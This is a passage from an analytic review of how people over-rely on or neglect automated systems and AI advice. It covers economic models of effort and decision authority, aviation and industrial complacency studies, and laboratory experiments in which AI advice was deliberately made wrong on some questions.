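The same assumption also implies that distrusting the machine never reduces accuracy. A recruiter who underrates the machine works on more cases, and her work always gives the right answer. If the precision is 5 and she thinks the scores are random, her accuracy rises from 99.3% to 100%, but the extra effort lowers her payoff from 0.984 to 0.900.

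Distrust makes the recruiter whose effort is right 85% of the time much less accurate. With scores of precision 5, she would be right about 98% of the time if she knew how precise they were. If she thinks they are random, she examines every candidate herself and is right 85% of the time. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that his assumption excludes cases in which the AI is more accurate than an overconfident person. Those are the usual cases of algorithm aversion, so his result gives no general reason to encourage distrust.

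### Who should make the final decision

An employer may be able to keep people attentive by choosing who makes the final decision. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider a firm that must choose one of several projects. An AI has probability $E$ of finding out what the projects are worth. A worker can find out too, and the harder she works, the more likely she is to succeed. The firm gives the final decision to either the AI or the worker, and the other reports what it found. The AI always favours the project the firm prefers, but the worker may prefer a different one.

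If the AI decides, the worker's findings matter only when the AI has found nothing. If the worker decides, her findings also let her choose the option she prefers over the one the firm prefers, so she works at least as hard as she would if the AI decided. A better AI reduces her effort in both cases, except when she decides and gets nothing from the firm's preferred option.

A numerical case shows what the firm has to weigh. Let the AI succeed half the time, let the firm's favourite be worth 1 to the firm and 0.5 to the worker, and let her own favourite be worth 1 to her and 0.9 to the firm. Let a probability $e$ of success cost her $e^2/2$ in effort. She chooses $e$ = 0.5 if the AI decides and 0.75 if she does. The firm earns 0.725 when the AI decides and 0.80 when she does, so it should leave the decision to her. If her favourite were worth only 0.5 to the firm, the figures would be 0.625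 and 0.50, and the AI should decide. (A shortcut formula in the working paper would give the AI the decision in both cases, but it has the ratio of the two effort levels upside down.)

The firm may prefer a worse AI even when the firm and the worker want exactly the same project. With the same effort costs, the firm earns 1 when the AI never succeeds, 0.75 when it succeeds half the time, and 1 again when it always succeeds. The firm loses because it benefits from the worker's effort without bearing the cost, so the harm again falls on someone other than the worker.

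As in Dell'Acqua's model, the loss is that large because the worker is very capable. In this example, she finds the best project every time without AI. If the reward were smaller, so that she found it 60% of the time on her own, improving the AI would hurt the firm only until the AI succeeded one time in six. Up to that point, the chance of finding the project would fall by less than two percentage points in total. If she found it half the time or less on her own, every improvement would help.

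Athey and colleagues sort AI systems into four types according to who decides and whether the firm wants the best available system. A "replacement" AI makes the decision, and the firm wants it to be as good as possible. An "augmentation" AI helps a person decide, and the firm benefits from improving it. An "unreliable" AI also makes the decision, but the firm keeps it less capable than it could be so that the worker stays alert for the occasions when it finds nothing. With an "antagonistic" AI, the worker has the final decision, but the firm biases the AI towards projects she dislikes so that she works harder to avoid falling back on its recommendation.

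Few employers would want to tell their staff or customers that they had deliberately done either of the last two things. Both also give up good advice on many cases to get more effort on a few. Athey told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs. Payment is a more obvious way to motivate them than either of these.

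### Paying people to check

Getting people to check by paying them for right answers becomes very expensive as advice improves. Suppose a worker has nothing at stake except a bonus for each right answer, and a check again costs 1 point and corrects 80% of errors. With advice that is 90% accurate, a bonus of 12.5 points is enough to make her check. At 99% accuracy it takes 125 points, and at 99.9% it takes 1,250. She would collect almost all of that money without checking, so only a very large bonus makes the rare errors worth checking for.

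Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon named this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a broader version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their version, the employer can use any rule that rewards accuracy, including spot checks and bonuses for a high overall score, but can never pay less than zero. Under every such rule, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as errors become rare, though some rules may slow that growth.

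Their remedy is for the employer to give deliberately wrong advice on a small share of tasks whose answers it already knows, and to pay the worker a bonus for correcting it. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a bonus of just over 25 points makes checking worthwhile and costs the employer about 1 point per task. That cost stays the same however accurate the AI becomes, because the worker is now looking for the planted errors.

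Yin and colleagues designed this scheme for data labelling, in which people correct labels that an AI has proposed. They recognise that the planted errors have to resemble the AI's natural mistakes, because workers who can tell the two apart can earn the bonus without checking anything else. Planting errors would be riskier in a clinic, where a doctor who missed one might act on it before anyone could intervene.

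An employer should also ask whether the checks are still worth the effort. With full stakes of 400, a check on advice that is 99% accurate takes 1 point of effort and prevents an average loss of 3.2 points, so falling effort is a problem. At 99.9% accuracy, the same check prevents an average loss of only 0.32 points, and the worker would do better to spend her time on something else.

### When skills depend on effort

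In the models above, a person's ability is fixed. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) lets it change with her effort. The paper models work that a person can do more or less of, such as writing a report or a program, instead of a choice between right and wrong answers. Her effort, her skill and the AI's assistance add up to a total input, and each further unit of input improves the result by less than the one before.

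They first assume that the person's skill is fixed and the AI is fully reliable, and they find no loss. The person works until more effort isn't worth the trouble. As the AI contributes more, she contributes less by the same amount, so the result stays the same. Once the AI and her skill together pass the point at which she would have stopped, she makes no effort and the result improves as the AI does.

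Next they let skill rise and fall. A person moves up a level at a rate that depends on her effort, and slips down a level at a constant rate. Output can now fall as assistance increases. Take one of the cases they simulate, with two skill levels worth 0 and 1 units of input, an output of $x/(1+x)$ from a total input of $x$, and an effort cost of 0.3 per unit. For people who think only of the present, the long-run averages come out like this:

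| AI assistance | Share of people with high skill | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 0.474 |
| 0.35 | 33% | 0.492 |
| 0.83 | 1% | 0.454 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 0.601 |

More assistance never lowers output at either skill level, but it makes low-skilled people stop practising, so fewer of them become skilled. At 0.83 units of assistance, average output is about 4% lower than with no AI. The loss disappears once the AI is good enough to make up for the missing skill. Aouad and colleagues prove that average output falls over some range of assistance if skills fade quickly and depend strongly enough on effort, and that in extreme cases almost all output can be lost. They expect the problem more in new and advanced skills, such as learning an unfamiliar programming library, than in basic ones that people rarely forget.

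Unreliable assistance can reduce output even if skills never change. Suppose a job takes one unit of work, which lowers the person's payoff by 0.3, and a finished job is worth 1. The AI either does the whole job or contributes nothing, and she has to decide how much to do before she knows which. She does all the work herself if the AI fails more than 30% of the time, so the job always gets done. If it fails 20% of the time, she leaves the job to the AI. Average output then drops from 1 to 0.8, but her average payoff rises from 0.7 to 0.8, just as the doctor gained when she stopped checking.

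In this example her effort stops all at once. When returns to effort diminish smoothly, the effect of a more capable but still unreliable AI depends on how they diminish. If the value of extra work falls at an increasing proportional rate, the AI lowers output at first and may raise it later. If the proportional rate is decreasing, output always rises. A person who could see whether the AI had failed before choosing her effort would avoid the loss.

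Skilled people are better at seeing this, and Aouad and colleagues show that the difference can eventually divide a workforce into people with high skill and people with low skill, with few in between. Novices who can't tell good output from bad may accept all of it and learn nothing, while more experienced colleagues spot the failures, put in the work and improve further. This doesn't happen if everyone is equally good at judging the output. The split is possible rather than predicted, since it requires a particular relation between work and output, and the proof shows only that some rates of forgetting and some sets of skill levels lead to it.

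Fading skills can also leave users worse off. In the simulated case above, the average payoff, after subtracting effort, keeps rising with assistance. If skills fade half as fast, it peaks at about 0.460 and then slips to 0.456 before recovering. This small loss occurs because people ignore how today's effort affects their future skill. Aouad and colleagues also model users who plan ahead. These users work harder while their skill is low, but their output can still fall as the AI improves. If they value future payoffs as much as present ones, their own long-run payoff cannot fall, because they could keep their old level of effort and benefit from the better assistance. Even then, an employer that needs the output, or will need skilled people when the AI fails, can be worse off.

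## Early experiments on people supervising automated systems

Long before anyone modelled the use of AI advice, engineers and psychologists worried that pilots flying on autopilot and operators in power stations and chemical plants would become less watchful when their machines worked well. In 1976 NASA's new Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, defined complacency as a self-satisfaction that can make people stop watching because they assume, without good reason, that all is well. Accident investigators took up the word, often without defining it. In 1981 Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, gave a talk titled "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes his paradox that experience, training and knowledge ought to prevent accidents but also lead crews to hurry through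 checklists and neglect their instruments.

### What automation leaves to the operator

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a plant can make human error a bigger problem instead of eliminating it. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators with the tasks they couldn't automate. The operators' job is then usually to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

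Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. A skilled operator brings a process to a new level with few adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching, a skilled operator may perform like a novice, and he has to act just when something unusual has gone wrong. He also lacks a feel for the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour early to get it. The first people to supervise automated plants had learned to run them manually, but Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have those skills.

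Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" cites Norman Mackworth's experiments from around 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare signals for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the signals instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. If a company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

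Bainbridge considered making the computer fail more often on purpose to keep operators alert, but rejected the idea because they would stop trusting the computer. Yin and colleagues' planted errors carry the same risk, although their workers earn a bonus for finding them. Bainbridge also mentions a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators went on making the decisions themselves, so checking the computer added to their work instead of replacing part of it.

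### Missing the failures of a steady machine

Bainbridge drew on industrial experience and scattered studies. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence that automation-induced complacency affects performance. Volunteers using a simple flight simulator kept a target centred with a joystick, managed fuel levels and watched engine gauges at the same time. An automatic system corrected most of the gauge faults, and the volunteers had to catch the rest. For some volunteers, the system corrected the same share of faults throughout, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

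After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33% of its failures, compared with 82% among people whose automation varied in reliability. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very well whether or not the reliability varied, so poor eyesight or confusing gauges can't explain the misses. People missed most failures when they had other things to do and nothing suggested that the automation's reliability might change.

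### Following a wrong prompt

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who did a simulated flying task with a computer aid to students who did it without one. The aid announced events and also recommended what to do, which makes it closer to AI advice. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while the others missed 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

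Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives more detail on what is almost certainly the same experiment. Eighty students each made eight flights of a little over eight minutes. They tracked a target with a joystick and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. The aid announced 94 of the 100 such events but recommended the wrong response to six of those 94. The students knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid was not.

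| Events | Number | Right with the aid | Right without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid recommended the right response | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid recommended the wrong response | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 follows by subtraction from the reported total.) With the aid, students gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about six on the events where the aid failed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick write in their abstract that people without the aid did better, which is true of the events where it failed but not of the task as a whole. Still, the aided students could have scored 88 by obeying every prompt and ignoring the instruments, and they actually scored less than one point more than that.

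The students underrated the aid. On average they thought that it caught about 81% of events and that 82% of its prompts were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. So overtrust, at least as a questionnaire measures it, is a poor explanation for the wrong prompts they followed. Students who felt that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" did follow more wrong prompts (a correlation of 0.66), and those who estimated that more of its prompts were wrong followed fewer (−0.44). The report's text states the opposite, that the most trusting students made the fewest errors, but this doesn't fit the labels in its table. The negative correlation also doesn't establish that suspicion protected anyone, since students who caught a wrong prompt would remember that there had been one.

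Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 more students, who worked alone or in pairs. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's prompts against the instruments, told another that they had to, and explained to a third the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every prompt. Only the explanation of the errors clearly helped, reducing the average number of wrong prompts followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but it had no effect on missed events. The instruction to check, the word on the screen and the presence of a co-pilot made no reliable difference to either kind of error. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to do, so a co-pilot who only had to watch the instruments might have been more useful. The same researchers found separately that making people accountable for their accuracy reduced both kinds of error.

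Professional pilots also relied too much on automation. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the warning alone would not justify a shutdown.

### False alarms and neglected aids

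In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Victor Riley called the two opposite failures "misuse" (over-reliance) and "disuse" (under-reliance), terms the field still uses.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even a very good detector can produce many of them. Suppose a detector catches 99% of fires and sounds falsely in only 1% of checks when there is no fire. If there is a fire in one check out of 10,000, only about one alarm in 100 is real. A crew that learns to ignore the alarm is right that it is usually false, but may ignore a real fire. Parasuraman and Riley blamed designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. They added a third term, abuse, for automating a job without regard to what is left for the person to do, a problem Bainbridge had described.

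Disuse also occurs with automation that has no alarm. The thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* compared how people combined a decision aid's judgements with their own against the statistically ideal way to combine them. The aid improved their decisions, but by far less than it could have, whatever form its judgements took. People came closest to the ideal with the least reliable aid, probably because there was little to gain from using it well.

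### Where attention goes

In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that complacency and automation bias are both largely effects of attention. A person with several tasks shifts her attention from the one the machine is handling to the ones she must do herself. While the machine works, this saves effort and may improve the rest of her work. She gets no sign that she has stopped checking, and each uneventful hour strengthens the habit, until a rare failure exposes it. She may also look at a contradictory gauge without registering what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are susceptible as well as novices, and that practice alone doesn't fix the problem.

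The 1993 experiment fits this account well, because the misses disappeared when people had only one task. Skitka's experiment fits less well, because students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it and reported the same effort. Any attention they withdrew from the instruments therefore did not visibly improve anything else. The effect of workload is also less simple than the account implies. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that people left most of the work to a computer when they were not busy and overrode it much more often when they were busy.

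Failures seem to matter partly because they remind people to check the automation. In the varying condition of the 1993 experiment, participants had such a reminder every twenty minutes, when the automation got worse. Giving control back to the operator now and then has a similar effect. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduces both results with a simple simulated network that learns from experience. Since the network has no attitudes, the results can occur without a complacent attitude.

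All these experiments probably understate how hard real monitoring is, because their automation failed so often. Even the more reliable automation in the 1993 study failed about once every five minutes, and Skitka's aid went wrong 12 times in 67 minutes, while a commercial pilot may go years without seeing a particular system fail.

### When a missed failure is good monitoring

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that most of this evidence does not show complacency. Even an ideal monitor would rarely check a system that rarely fails, because each check takes time from other tasks, so she would miss some failures. Counting missed failures therefore can't distinguish her from a careless monitor. To show complacency, researchers would need to show that a person checked less often than she should have. Calling people complacent also blames them, but Moray and Inagaki write, in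 a passage that Aerossurance quotes, that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

A small calculation shows how much an ideal monitor can miss. Suppose an operator glances at a gauge at random moments, $r$ times a minute on average. Faults occur $f$ times a minute, each is visible for $D$ minutes, and each missed fault costs $L$ points. A glance costs $c$ points, mostly in attention lost to other tasks. The chance that no glance falls within a given fault is $e^{-rD}$, so her average loss per minute is

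$$cr + fLe^{-rD}.$$

The loss is smallest when the share of faults she misses is

$$e^{-rD} = \frac{c}{fLD}.$$

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, she shouldn't look at all. With $c$ = 0.05, $L$ = 30 and faults that last ten seconds, the best policy changes like this:

| Average time between faults | Best number of glances per minute | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 13.8 | 10% |
| 50 minutes | 4.2 | 50% |
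| 100 minutes | 0 | 100% |

The objection is serious for the missed events in Skitka's experiment. Students without the aid had to find 100 events, while those with it had to find only the six that it failed to announce, so events that required watching were about 17 times rarer for them. If the students without the aid, who missed 3%, looked as often as was ideal, the formula implies that those with it should have missed about 50%. They missed 41%. This estimate is crude, since one glance can take in several instruments and nobody measured how much effort or attention a glance took. But it means that the large difference between the groups could have come from sensible monitoring.

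Obeying a wrong prompt is much harder to excuse than missing an unannounced event, so it is better evidence of over-reliance. A gauge in Skitka's task stayed in the red for ten seconds. With that value, the same figures imply that the effort of a glance was less than 1% as bad for a student as missing an event. About 6% of the prompts were wrong, so if a wrong response was as bad as a missed event, looking at the instrument before obeying a prompt was worth about eight times the effort. Students also needed to look only when a prompt appeared.

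The 1993 and 1999 experiments don't meet Moray and Inagaki's test because they counted errors, not how often people looked. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, applied the test to data from an earlier experiment by working out an ideal pattern of looking and the penalty for departing from it. People using automation with constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, the opposite of what growing complacency would produce. In this model, the ideal pattern was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the calculation above it depends heavily on how rare failures are. Whether people are judged complacent can therefore depend on the penalties the researcher assigns.

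An experiment that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published in 2008 comes closer to showing complacency directly. They gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial process, and recorded what information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis. People generally looked up less than they needed to confirm the diagnosis, and those who followed a wrong one tended to have checked least. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, though not fully. The researchers still compared people's checking with complete verification and made no allowance for the effort involved, so the experiment shows that people checked incompletely but not that more checking would have been worth it.

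### From autopilots to AI advice

Much of this should apply to a person who reads an AI system's answers all day. She also has other work, and the answers are usually good. After a long run of good ones, she has little reason to look closely at the next. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed would miss a decline in checking over time, because they treated each decision as a one-off. The early experiments lasted an hour or more, which gave people time to get used to the machine.

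The biggest difference is how hard it is to check the advice. Skitka's students could check a prompt by glancing at an instrument that was always right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a legal dispute may have to find and read several cases, and the sources may disagree. The 65% rate at which students followed wrong prompts therefore can't be used to measure how careless people are with AI advice.

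Missed events also take a different form with chatbots. An autopilot runs continuously, and its supervisor has to notice when it fails to report a problem. A chatbot answers when someone asks, and asking at least draws her attention to the subject. But she can miss whatever the answer leaves out, because nothing like a gauge's red zone shows her the omission. ChatGPT, for example, gave the surgeons figures without raising the question of their patient's dose.

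Drivers who use driver assistance and people who supervise AI agents on long tasks closely resemble Bainbridge's operators. Crashes involving driver assistance have also become a source of evidence. Bainbridge proposed that when a person has to supervise a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. An agent that writes code faster than anyone can read it doesn't meet that condition, however attentive its supervisor is.

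## Laboratory experiments with right and wrong AI advice

Skitka could count how often students obeyed a wrong prompt because she had decided in advance which prompts would be wrong. Many laboratory experiments with AI advice work the same way. The experimenter picks questions with known answers, makes the AI wrong on some of them, and compares people's accuracy with right and wrong advice. If the experimenter chooses at random which questions get wrong advice, a difference in accuracy must come from the advice and not from harder questions.

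*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) uses the traditional measures of over-reliance, under which a person can count as over-reliant even if she would have made the same mistake without the advice.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people adopt an AI's answers with minimal scrutiny, a behavior they call cognitive surrender. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a problem to a tool but keeps thinking about it.

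Participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In a standard example, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people think of 100 minutes. Most participants had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) next to each puzzle and could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. The 1,372 participants gave 9,593 answers.

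In the first study, 121 people in a university laboratory worked on the puzzles alone and 238 could consult the AI. The second group consulted it on 54.4% of the puzzles where it was right and 52.8% of those where it was wrong. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% of the puzzles where it was right and 31.5% of those where it was wrong. These last two figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

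The 79.8% figure overstates the harm the advice did. The AI's wrong answer was the one people tend to give anyway, and people without the AI got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. If those who consulted it would have done equally badly alone, its wrong answers led them to make errors they would not have made alone on roughly a quarter of the puzzles where they saw them. The true share may be smaller, because people who enjoyed effortful thinking consulted the AI less, so those who did consult it may have been weaker at the puzzles. Nobody had to answer before consulting the AI, so there is no record of who changed their mind.

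Shaw and Nave then changed the conditions. In the second study, 485 people had access to the AI on all puzzles but one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, 450 people had the same access and no time limit. About half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right.

| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Solved without AI | Solved with AI available |
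|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% | 63.3% |

(The 51% is the average of the 71.0% and 31.5% above.)

In every condition but one, people solved more puzzles with an AI that was wrong half the time than with no AI. The differences are only five to seven percentage points, and in the second and third studies the figure without AI comes from a single puzzle per person, so no single row is strong evidence. The AI helped overall because right advice raised accuracy more than wrong advice lowered it, by 25 points against 14 in the first study. If people had treated a worse AI the same way, they would have done as well with it as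 without it if it was right on only about 36% of the puzzles. For someone who solves fewer than half of these puzzles alone, accepting most of the answers was not a bad policy, although she would have done much better if she could have spotted the wrong ones.

The exception is the group with bonuses and feedback. These people solved 64% of the puzzles alone, so an AI that was right half the time could help them little on average. They also rejected wrong answers about twice as often as the comparison group (42.3% against 20.0%) and followed right answers slightly more. General distrust would have made them follow right answers less, so they must have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. We cannot tell how much of this came from the bonuses and how much from the feedback, which also revealed that the AI was often wrong. Participants who hardly used the AI improved just as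 clearly, from 44.7% to 64.6%, so the bonuses and feedback made people think harder about the puzzles as well as about the advice.

Time pressure did not make people follow wrong advice more often. It lowered accuracy by about 14 points without the AI and 13 with it. Shaw and Nave write that right advice protects people from the effects of time pressure, and there is some evidence for this among people who used the AI at least twice. When the advice was right, these frequent users' accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3% under time pressure, compared with a fall from 51.5% to 34.0% among people who used the AI once or never. When the advice was wrong, the frequent users' accuracy under time pressure was only 12.1%. Averaged over right and wrong advice, they did better than the others under time pressure (about 42% against 34%) and about the same without it. People chose how often to use the AI,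 so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

### Did people stop thinking?

It is harder to establish whether any of this was "surrender". Across the three studies, when people consulted the AI and received a wrong answer, they gave that answer 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave classify as surrender. They classify another 19.7% as offloading because the person rejected the AI's answer and was right. In the remaining 7.1%, the person rejected it and was still wrong. This classification is based on the answers people gave, so whether they had stopped thinking for themselves has to be inferred. Someone who works on the widget puzzle for two minutes, arrives at 100 and finds that the AI agrees would count as having surrendered.

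In the first study, people with the AI rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0% on average, against 65.3% for those without it, although they solved only about five percentage points more of the problems. Their confidence did not reliably fall as they saw more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect. The AI may therefore make people less likely to check their answers by making them feel surer of them.

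People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence were less likely to. Some of the high scorers may have seen that the answers were wrong without any extra effort.

### Making wrong advice easier to reject

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, explanations should reduce over-reliance only when they are easier to check than the problem is to solve. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), which reports five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check. This could explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. In the experiment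 by Bansal and colleagues, for example, checking the explanation of an answer to a law school admission question may have taken nearly as much thought as answering the question.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs that made AI advice slower to accept. People had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or click to see it. Among 199 participants, those who used these designs over-relied less than those who immediately saw a recommendation and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs helped people more if they had a high need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

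Later evidence suggests that each design has its own drawback. In the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people who committed to a judgement first accepted advice at a rate closer to the ideal but became slightly worse at choosing when to accept it. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested advice on request. Participants chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person, such as Daniel, a 31-year-old cook who wants to become more flexible and lose weight. When they had to click to see the AI's suggestion, people with a high need for cognition did so 52% of the time and people with a low one only 21%. The second group therefore got little advice, which protected them from the AI's errors but also meant they missed its correct suggestions,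 which were three quarters of the total.

### Thinking hard and still accepting the error

Buçinca and colleagues found that people who think more do not always accept fewer errors, although all these designs assume that they will. Some of their participants saw a recommendation with an explanation. Others saw only the explanation, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals", and had to work out which set it favoured. In earlier research, people had learned more about the subject when the recommendation was left out, which suggested that they were thinking more. The team measured learning with later questions that people answered without the AI.

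In an experiment with 316 people, explanations alone led to more over-reliance than other kinds of help, including full recommendations. Across participants, over-reliance and learning were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.008). A later experiment with 964 people tested the prediction that those who saw only explanations would both learn more and over-rely more than those who also saw recommendations. Both effects appeared only in people with a low need for cognition. Even for them, the results were only just statistically significant, and learning did not differ reliably across the six conditions overall.

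The researchers paired the wrong advice with explanations that were true but irrelevant, which helps to explain the result. Someone advising Daniel might have read that running makes the most of the intensity he is capable of, which doesn't help with flexibility. A person could think carefully about that explanation and still pick the wrong exercises. In the mazes, by contrast, people could use an easy explanation to see that the AI was wrong. Extra thought seems to protect people when they give it to something that would reveal the error, but an explanation can draw their attention elsewhere. The invented radiologist followed the same pattern, measuring the lesion carefully and then giving in to a wrong suggestion.

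### Rejecting right advice

Other experiments have found the opposite error, in which people rely too little on algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. This is the classic evidence for algorithm aversion. By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that lay people often give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

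Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured both how people responded to AI advice and how much it reduced their effort. In July 2024, 1,501 US adults each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. With each statement they saw an estimate, derived from GPT-4o, of the probability that it was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates, so that about 80% of statements given an 80% estimate were true, and told participants this. The AI's mistakes were genuine, not planted by the researchers. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct judgement plus a chance of $20, and saw the right answer after each statement.

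Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly what they would have scored by always following the AI (73.3%). But they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others:

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy if people always followed the AI | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People improved on the AI when it was unsure, but did slightly worse than it when it was fairly confident, because they overruled it too often. They also worked less when it was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated 50% likely to be true. So they relied too little on the AI for the same statements they put less effort into. This doesn't fit the simple model of acceptance, in which people save effort by accepting the advice.

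Overconfidence would explain why participants were reluctant both to look statements up and to defer to the AI, since someone who is too sure of a hunch sees little reason to do either. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that participants gave about the right weight to the AI's estimates and too much to their own knowledge. Showing such people how often they are wrong would probably help more than telling them that the AI is reliable.

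The experiment also tests Dell'Acqua's prediction that better advice can lower joint accuracy by reducing effort. Agarwal and colleagues found no such drop, and estimated that the lost effort made people's own information only slightly worse. The theory implies roughly this result for the task, because joint accuracy can drop a lot only if people are nearly always right when they try. In a second stage, participants without the AI's estimates were right only 68.9% of the time, and calling every statement true would have scored about 65%.

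Accuracy in the second stage was 72.3% when people saw the AI's estimates. It was higher still, at 74.9%, when the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest with its estimates in view. When people decided the rest without seeing the estimates, accuracy was 74.7%, so showing them the AI's advice on those statements made almost no difference.

### Advice that sometimes isn't there

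Designers can also reduce over-reliance by withholding doubtful advice. Among the designs Buçinca and colleagues tested, those with the highest accuracy often showed nothing when the AI was wrong. With one of them, people with a low need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI alone. Those designs relied on the researchers knowing which suggestions were wrong. A real system can only withhold advice when its confidence is low, and people might react to the gaps by ignoring the advice they do get.

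*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied this reaction in 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options, and the AI always recommended one of them, so the experiment concerns under-reliance rather than acceptance of errors. One group received advice every time. The other group had read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

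The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the 115 who rated their financial skills highest, 38.2% of final decisions followed the advice in the group that always received it, compared with 53.3% in the group with gaps. Among everyone else, acceptance was 73.4% without gaps and 68.1% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy at the start made no detectable difference to the effect.

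For the self-rated experts, the gaps appear to have prevented a decline in acceptance of advice. When their own first answer was bad, experts who always received advice accepted the advice 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while those with gaps went from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that experts tire of comparing each recommendation with their own view, and the experts with gaps did report less mental effort (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). But they estimate that this difference in effort explains only 2.3 of the about 15 percentage points that the gaps added to acceptance.

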